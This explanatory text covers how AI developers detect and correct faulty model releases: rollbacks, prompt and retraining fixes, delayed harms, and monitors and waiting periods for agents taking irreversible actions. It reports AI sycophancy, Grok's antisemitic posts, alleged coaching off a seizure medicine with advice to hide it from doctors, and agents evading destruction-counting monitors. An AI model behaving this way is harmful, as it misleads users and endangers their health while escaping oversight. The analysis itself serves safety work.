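The damage stopped at a quarter of the blocks because the program worked through only about 22 a minute. A hard limit of 50 deletions without human approval would have stopped the program in a little over two minutes. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or affect too much.

Stopping the program did not restore what it had deleted. Customers or engineers could switch about 800 of the blocks back on, but the other 300 or so had also lost their settings. Engineers needed until 23:03, more than four hours after stopping the program, to restore them all.

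### What to try first, and when it fails

The best first response is usually to return to the previous version, if it is safe. Google tells its engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". But engineers must know which change to reverse. In November, Cloudflare's engineers did not at first suspect the bot file, and nothing obviously connected a database permission to a storage service.

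The previous version may also share the flaw. While looking for the cause that day, Cloudflare moved some internal services to an older version of its software. That version didn't crash, but it couldn't read the file properly either and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. This was an improvement for services that didn't use the score, but customers who used it to block bots turned away many genuine visitors. Knight Capital's rollback in 2012 was much worse because it spread the fault to healthy servers.

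A rollback can also fail because users have adapted to the new version or data has been changed to fit it. Suppose the new assistant saves notes about each user in a format the old one cannot read. Going back after an hour would lose very little, but after two months users might lose notes about their allergies or medicines, and the old version could give them dangerous advice that it would not have given before. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old format until it no longer expects to roll back.

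If rolling back is unsafe, the developer can disable the faulty feature. This works when the harm comes from a separate component, such as a tool that sends payments, and nothing important depends on that component. It does not work for flattery, which can appear in any answer. The December outage also shows that developers need to test the off switch on every kind of feature it may have to stop.

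When neither option works, a narrow temporary change can reduce the harm while engineers prepare a proper repair. But people may forget why the change is there. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether they had a plan to undo their emergency changes or had let them become permanent.

Removing a temporary change can be risky too. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers added a workaround because Claude occasionally dropped the most likely next word. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug the workaround had been hiding. InfoQ reports that the bug affected one model, Claude Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks. A temporary change should therefore have an owner, an expiry date and a test for the fault it hides, and it should be removed in stages, like any other change.

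The permanent repair comes last. If an earlier measure has worked, the repair can go through the normal stages. If none has, the developer needs an emergency route with shorter stages. Even a stage of a few minutes would have caught Cloudflare's December fault. For the assistant, a stage that short would reveal a fix that crashes but not one that harms 1 user in 10,000. The emergency stage should therefore last most of a day, unless the faulty version is so dangerous that shutting it down is better than waiting.

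### Correcting a model through its prompt

Editing the system prompt is usually the quickest way to change a model's behavior. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o in 2025 before starting the slower rollback. But a prompt is a kind of configuration, and a developer that carefully stages new models may still send prompt changes to everyone at once, as Cloudflare did with its configuration changes.

According to Fortune (2025), xAI had changed the prompt for its chatbot, Grok, to warn it not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025, xAI went further and told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if they were substantiated. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

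This correction may not have caused the posts. xAI blamed a separate code update that had restored obsolete instructions. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that those instructions were live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot on X. By either account, a change of instructions altered the model's behavior without retraining. According to Maginative, Elon Musk, xAI's owner, later wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the underlying model.

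The three faults that Anthropic introduced into Claude Code in 2026 also began as attempts to improve something else. Two were changes meant to reduce delays, and the third was a prompt instruction meant to make a wordy model briefer. Anthropic now tests every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model separately. It also promises a waiting period, broader tests and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the model less capable.

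Instructions may not work well even when they do no damage. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured how much six models changed their answers to debate questions when the user hinted at one answer or the other. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the effect moderately in some and increased it in others. The instruction helped least when users sounded most certain, which is when the models were most sycophantic.

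A longer prompt worked much better. It gave ten worked examples in which the model considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite. When users sounded certain, this prompt reduced the difference in how often Claude Opus answered yes from about 25-fold to almost none. But it made Claude Haiku, which already tended to contradict users, do so even more. The same prompt can correct one model and make another worse, which supports Anthropic's decision to test each model separately.

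In the running example, suppose a prompt change halves the faulty version's harm and retraining takes ten days. Users would suffer 5,000 harms in that time, compared with 10,000 if the developer did nothing and 1,000 if it rolled back. The prompt change would have to remove 90% of the harm to match the rollback, but it is still useful during a slow rollback. If the rollback reaches users steadily over 24 hours, the faulty version causes about 500 more harms, and a prompt change that takes effect at the start would prevent about half of them.

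### Correcting a model through retraining

Retraining can change behavior more deeply, but it takes longer and can miss models already in training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

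OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and the new model had the habit even without the personality. The company added an instruction to the model's coding prompt as a stopgap. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice and also covered raccoons and pigeons. If the habit had been giving dangerous advice, disabling the personality would have removed its main source in existing models, but the next model would still have needed a separate correction.

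The goblins also show that training intended for one situation can change behavior in others. As mentions of goblins increased with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A correction can also change behavior outside the situation it was meant for. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without evidence, then tested whether the models would still correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence.

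In the worst case, training made a Llama model 33 percentage points less likely to give in to unsupported objections, but also about 50 points less likely to accept good evidence. A Qwen model that had resisted pressure best before training gave in more often afterward on all four question sets. Training for both goals together helped, but the two abilities still did not improve together in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviors, which may explain why it is hard to change only one.

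*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports a similar problem. Models that had learned from examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of valid corrections, while the paper's method, which trains the model's reasoning, raised this to 65% to 80%. The experiments used fairly small models, and larger ones may be better at resisting users without rejecting valid corrections. Still, the results give developers good reason to test whether a fix has introduced the opposite fault.

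Suppose users of the assistant offer a valid correction in 1% of conversations, or 100,000 a day. If a fix for flattery makes the assistant 50 percentage points less likely to accept these corrections, it will reject 50,000 more of them each day. Most of the uncorrected mistakes will be trivial, but some may concern medicines or money. A canary that measures only flattery would miss these rejections, so the fix would look like a complete success.

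Users may also object to a fix that works. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, and OpenAI at first removed the older model. Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that a backlash over the new model's colder personality forced OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw a model that people depended on in their work. Some of the attachment was emotional. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality.

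Making the new model warmer as a remedy could bring back the original fault. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) finds that such training also makes models more sycophantic. If the old model's faults are mild, it is reasonable to keep it available for a while so that people have time to adjust. If it is harming people, the developer should withdraw it quickly and help those who depended on it, for example by warning them beforehand and letting them export their conversations.

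## Harm that appears late or cannot be undone

A rollback protects only the people a fault has not yet harmed, and nobody orders one before noticing the harm. If harm takes weeks to appear, most of it may already be unavoidable by the time anyone has a reason to act.

Suppose each harm from the assistant's faulty version becomes visible 30 days after the conversation that caused it, as it might if the assistant persuaded users to stop taking a medicine and their health declined slowly. The developer releases the version to 1% of traffic for three days, to 10% for three more and then to everyone. Both early stages look perfect. By the end of day 30, the version has caused

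3 × 10 + 3 × 100 + 24 × 1,000 = 24,330 harms

and nobody has seen any of them. If the developer had held the version at 1% for those 30 days, it would have caused 300.

The first ten harms appear on day 31. Even if the developer rolls back that morning, the remaining harms will still appear. The daily count rises from 10 to 100 and then to 1,000 within a week, and stays at 1,000 for 24 days. Staff who did not know about the delay could easily conclude that the rollback had made things worse.

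The table shows how many harms the version causes before the first one is visible, for different delays.

| Delay before a harm is visible | Harms by then, normal rollout | Harms by then, held at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 30 | 30 |
| 7 days | 1,330 | 70 |
| 30 days | 24,330 | 300 |
| 18 months | about 542,000 | about 5,500 |

A hold helps only if it outlasts the delay, and developers seldom know the delay in advance.

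### Harm that stays under a daily limit

Harm that is visible immediately can also accumulate unchecked if the developer limits only its rate. A version that causes 199 harms a day never exceeds the assistant's error budget of 200, because each day's harms drop out of the count a month later. In a year, that version harms 72,635 people, about 36,000 more than the old version would have.

Rates are even less suitable for catastrophes. In an illustrative calculation by Nagaraj and Lee, an AI agent causes about 660 irreversible catastrophes in a million sessions. A limit of 1 per 1,000 sessions would allow 1,000, so this agent would pass.

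### How researchers found the harm from rofecoxib

The US Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck withdrew it on September 30, 2004, after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. Connecticut Public (2004) reported that day that 2 million people were taking the drug and more than 84 million had taken it at some time, according to Merck.

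In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues report on a trial that tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. In the trial, 1,287 patients took the drug and 1,299 took a placebo. A committee that did not know who had taken which confirmed 46 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group, or 1.50 and 0.78 events per 100 patients per year. The two groups had similar rates for the first 18 months.

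If all 2 million users had the added risk seen in the trial, the drug was causing about 14,400 extra events a year. This figure is rough because people who take a painkiller for a few weeks may face a different risk from those who take it daily for years. But even at the trial's rate, a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have seen only one extra event about every three years. Such patients sometimes have heart attacks without the drug, so only a comparison group could show that some of the events were extra.

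Researchers disagree about whether the harm began late. The trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), added at least a year of follow-up after patients stopped treatment and found that the data fit an early rise in risk that lasted for a year after the last dose. AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals* summarizes an analysis of several trials with 52 heart attacks among rofecoxib patients and 12 in the control groups. The researchers who did that analysis also dispute the claim that the drug was safe for the first 18 months.

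Part of the delay may therefore be the time it took for enough events to accumulate. If rofecoxib nearly doubled the risk from the first day, the bowel trial would have had about 10 events against 5 in its first six months, a difference that chance could easily hide. A trial ten times as large would have had about 100 against 50, which is hard to miss. A larger canary therefore reveals a rare harm sooner if the harm starts at once, but a harm that takes 18 months to develop can only be found by waiting.

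Health records might have revealed rofecoxib's heart risks earlier. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used California patient records from 1999 to 2001 to compare 8,143 people who had heart attacks or sudden cardiac deaths with similar people who did not. Patients on rofecoxib had 1.59 times the odds of those on celecoxib, a similar drug. At high doses of rofecoxib, the odds were 3.58 times as high, though the plausible range was 1.27 to 10.11. The records existed almost three years before Merck withdrew the drug, but the study came out five months after the withdrawal.

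Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *Tell Tale Heart*, looked back at admissions to two Boston hospitals. Eight months after rofecoxib's launch, heart-attack admissions were two standard deviations above normal. However, a monthly count goes that high by chance about once every four years, and the count would not have linked the increase to a particular drug.

*Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) provides a more realistic test. It applied sequential tests to past data from nine American health plans. The tests detected four of five known drug harms and raised no false alarms on two pairings of a drug with an illness it does not cause. The signals came 13 to 39 months after monitoring began. A signal for rofecoxib within that range would have come at least two years before its withdrawal, but still after millions of people had taken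 it.

### Slow harms from AI products

An AI product may cause harm that builds up over many conversations, none of them harmful by itself. The developer then cannot measure a rate of harm per conversation and has to compare people instead.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, even though about 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not for company. The two-week group also saw more people in person.

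The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment. By then, the two-week group also felt more competent and autonomous than the other group, a difference that had not been clear on day 14. A canary that ended after two weeks would have missed these effects.

The study found that giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Its results are also limited because participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. Only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up survey, so the people who remained may have differed in other ways. Stopping helped people with older accounts more, but the benefit did not vary with daily hours of use. This is consistent with harm that accumulates over months, but people with older accounts may differ from newer users in other respects.

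*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence over a longer period. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who remained more engaged with chatbots tended to spend less time with others in person and to report lower well-being. The links were weak, and almost two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. Because the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, unhappiness may have led people to the chatbots rather than the reverse.

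Shorter experiments have had mixed results. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in 2025. Emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke, and people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent.

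Three or four weeks may also be long enough to see a benefit but too short to see the harm that follows. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites one experiment in which an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness, and other research finding that continued use could deepen the isolation that led people to it. If both findings are right, a team relying on a short canary would favor the version that does more harm over time.

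The evidence on delusions comes from far fewer people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzed about 391,000 messages from 19 users. Nine of the logs contained invented scientific theories, such as methods of traveling faster than light, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. Users averaged about 250 conversations each, so a reviewer who read only one might not notice the delusion. The sample was small and self-selected, with no comparison group, so the study can describe how such episodes develop, but not how common they are or whether the chatbot caused them.

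IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, are suing OpenAI. They allege that GPT-4o made their daughter a 25-day plan to stop taking a seizure medicine and advised her to hide it from her doctors, and that she later died. These allegations are unproven. A 25-day plan would give a developer more than three weeks to intervene, but only if the plan itself, rather than its outcome, triggered an alarm.

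Loss of skill is hard to notice while the AI is still helping. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) includes a reading experiment with 168 people. After the researchers took the AI away, those who had used it skipped more problems than the control group and solved 76% of the remaining problems, compared with the control group's 89%. The test came soon after the help ended, so it doesn't show a lasting loss.

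In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Those who asked were faster with the AI than they later were alone, so a developer who measured only assisted work would have overestimated their unaided speed. But people chose whether to ask for help, and weaker solvers may have asked more often.

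The best-known evidence from real work on whether using AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that after clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. Critics replied that the study covered only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

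### Can monitoring prevent an irreversible event?

With slow harms, the warning comes after many people have already used the product. With an irreversible action, even an immediate warning can be too late. Nagaraj and Lee turn this into a theorem. If catastrophes occur at an average rate of Λ per month, the chance of at least one in T months is

1 − e^(−ΛT)

At a rate of 1% a month, the chance over a year is about 11%. In their model, it stays at 11% no matter how many monitors the operator runs, how often they check or how much power they have to intervene. The operator can reduce it only by lowering the monthly rate, Λ, which requires taking the dangerous action out of the agent's reach. Halving Λ to 0.5% a month reduces the yearly chance to about 6%.

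The theorem depends on the assumption that review cannot intercept the action, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. In the model, the irreversible step takes no time, and its rate depends only on which actions the agent has available. The operator therefore learns of the step at the moment it is complete. Nagaraj and Lee defend the assumption openly, and they still see a use for monitoring because it can contain reversible harms.

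The theorem assumes that interventions never change how often catastrophes occur. This is realistic when an agent emails a trade secret to a stranger or makes a payment that settles instantly, and nothing unusual happens beforehand. It is much less realistic when there are warning signs. If an agent spends an hour searching for a password before it deletes a database, a monitor that pauses it during that hour prevents the deletion. The Hugging Face breach also had warning signs, according to OpenAI. The theorem also covers only the chance of a first catastrophe, and a pause after the first can still prevent a second.

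The assumption also fails if an action takes some time to become final. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a settlement delay, a confirmation step or a commitment made in stages gives the operator some control over the risk. They count these measures as prevention because they change what the agent can do. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on alarms that sound after the agent has acted, not against approval steps.

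To be useful, the interval has to satisfy

waiting period > time to detect + time to react

This is related to the limit on a system's speed multiplied by the time between corrections. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, a monitor needs about 35 checks to detect with confidence that a trading agent has gone wrong. That takes 3.5 seconds if it checks every tenth of a second, but more than 17 minutes if it checks every 30 seconds, in which case a ten-minute hold on payments would be too short.

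A delay also doesn't help if the monitors measure the wrong thing. In another of their examples, every monitor counts a coding agent's destructive operations, but none records what the agent destroys. The agent could switch from deleting scratch files to deleting the main code without changing the count, and neither a longer delay nor more monitors of the same kind would detect the switch.

### Longer holds and cumulative limits

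If harms take 30 days to appear, the developer can hold the new version at 1% for 31 days, which leaves one day to count them. Everyone else then waits a month for any improvement. If the new version is ten times as safe as the old one, a normal rollout would prevent about 2,160 more harms than the hold over the first 30 days. If it is the faulty version, the hold would prevent about 21,600 more. On these figures, the hold is worthwhile if the chance of a delayed fault is more than 1 in 11. For a harm that takes 18 months to appear, hardly any developer could wait, and the version would probably be obsolete by then.

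A cumulative limit catches harm that stays below a daily threshold. For example, the developer could stop a version once it had caused 5,000 more harms than the old version would have. The version with 199 harms a day would reach this limit after 51 days. The limit should count only the extra harms, because any version that does some harm eventually reaches a fixed total, and even the old version would cause 5,000 harms in 50 days.

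Counting visible harms still fails when the harms appear late. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes that before each action, a program outside the agents estimate the loss that would probably remain after refunds and other recovery. The program would subtract that loss from a shared budget and refuse the action if too little is left.

Mohammadi tested this on a simulated company with 50 purchasing agents. Each agent could spend up to $50,000 per purchase, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss. A price alert led many agents to try to buy at the same time. With caps on individual purchases, the loss averaged 2.4 times the company's limit, and 48 times with 1,000 agents. With a circuit breaker that stopped the agents once observed losses reached the limit, the final loss was 1.03 times the limit if losses were visible immediately, but 2.2 times if they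 appeared late. With the shared budget, the loss stayed within the limit in all 300 runs.

The budget achieved this partly by letting through only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and some of those it refused may have been good. The method also depends on accurate prices. If the program treats a binding contract as an order that the company can cancel, it will charge too little. A developer could hardly put a price on each piece of medical advice, so this kind of budget is better suited to agents that spend money than to the assistant.

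### Comparison groups and early indicators

After releasing a new version, a developer can keep a small random group of users on the old one for months or years. Like the placebo group in the rofecoxib trial, this group shows how much harm would have happened anyway. By a standard rule, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations if each group has

16 ÷ d² people

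Detecting an effect as small as the one on loneliness, a tenth of a standard deviation, requires about 1,600 people in each group. Detecting an effect a third that size requires about 14,400 in each group, which is still easy for a service with millions of users.

The developer has to keep the old model running, and the people who stay on it miss improvements and safety fixes. Some of them will also use other assistants, which makes the comparison with users of the new model less reliable. The comparison can reveal harm but doesn't limit it, because nearly everyone else already has the new version.

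A comparison with the old version cannot reveal harm that both versions do. If both make people equally lonely, the two groups will look alike, so the developer needs a third group that uses no assistant. Zhao and colleagues recruited people who were willing to stop using one for $40 a week. Paying 1,600 people at that rate would cost $128,000 for two weeks and about $3.3 million for a year. Recruitment is probably a bigger obstacle than money, because the people who depend most on an assistant are the least likely to give it up for a year.

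Early indicators can shorten the wait for evidence of harm. In the rofecoxib trial, reports of heart failure and fluid in the lungs began to differ between the groups after about five months, more than a year before the clotting events did. The rate of these reports was 4.6 times as high with rofecoxib, though the plausible range was 1.5 to 18.8 and the outside committee had not checked them. This evidence was too uncertain to prove the drug was dangerous, but it might have justified extra monitoring.

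Developers can check for some early signs of harm before release. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests models on 677 conversation histories from 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and uses another model to check the replies for behavior typical of such spirals. It finds that current chatbots still show this behavior. The test needs no new users, but like any grader, it becomes a poor warning if developers also train models to pass it.

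Heavy use might be another indicator. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots more intensively at the start relied on them more for companionship a year later. A developer could extend the hold whenever a new version sharply increases heavy use. Many companies would find this hard to accept because they normally treat such an increase as a success.

### Waiting periods and withheld capabilities

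Waiting periods cause little trouble for actions that are rarely urgent. A company can hold large payments for a day or keep deleted files for a month, though some payments will be late and the files will need extra storage. Having a person approve each action takes more work. If 1,000 agents each propose one irreversible action a day and each review takes two minutes, the company needs about 33 hours of reviewing a day, or just over four full-time reviewers. With that workload, reviewers may start to approve actions without reading them properly.

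Users expect an assistant to answer immediately, so its answers can't be delayed for a day. But a second model could take a few seconds to check any answer about stopping a medicine before the user sees it. Like any filter, this check would make some mistakes.

The most reliable measure is to withhold the capability. Nagaraj and Lee point out that companies already do this, for example by denying coding agents the credentials for live systems or removing a customer service agent's power to make payments. This protection is weaker in practice than in their model, because an agent that cannot make a payment may persuade a customer or another agent to make it.

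An agent that is barred from taking irreversible actions can do less work. Suppose an agent saves a company $100,000 a year by deleting old databases, but has a 1% chance each year of destroying one worth $50 million. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, five times the saving. Unless the company can make the deletions reversible, it should leave them to a person who is less likely to make that mistake.
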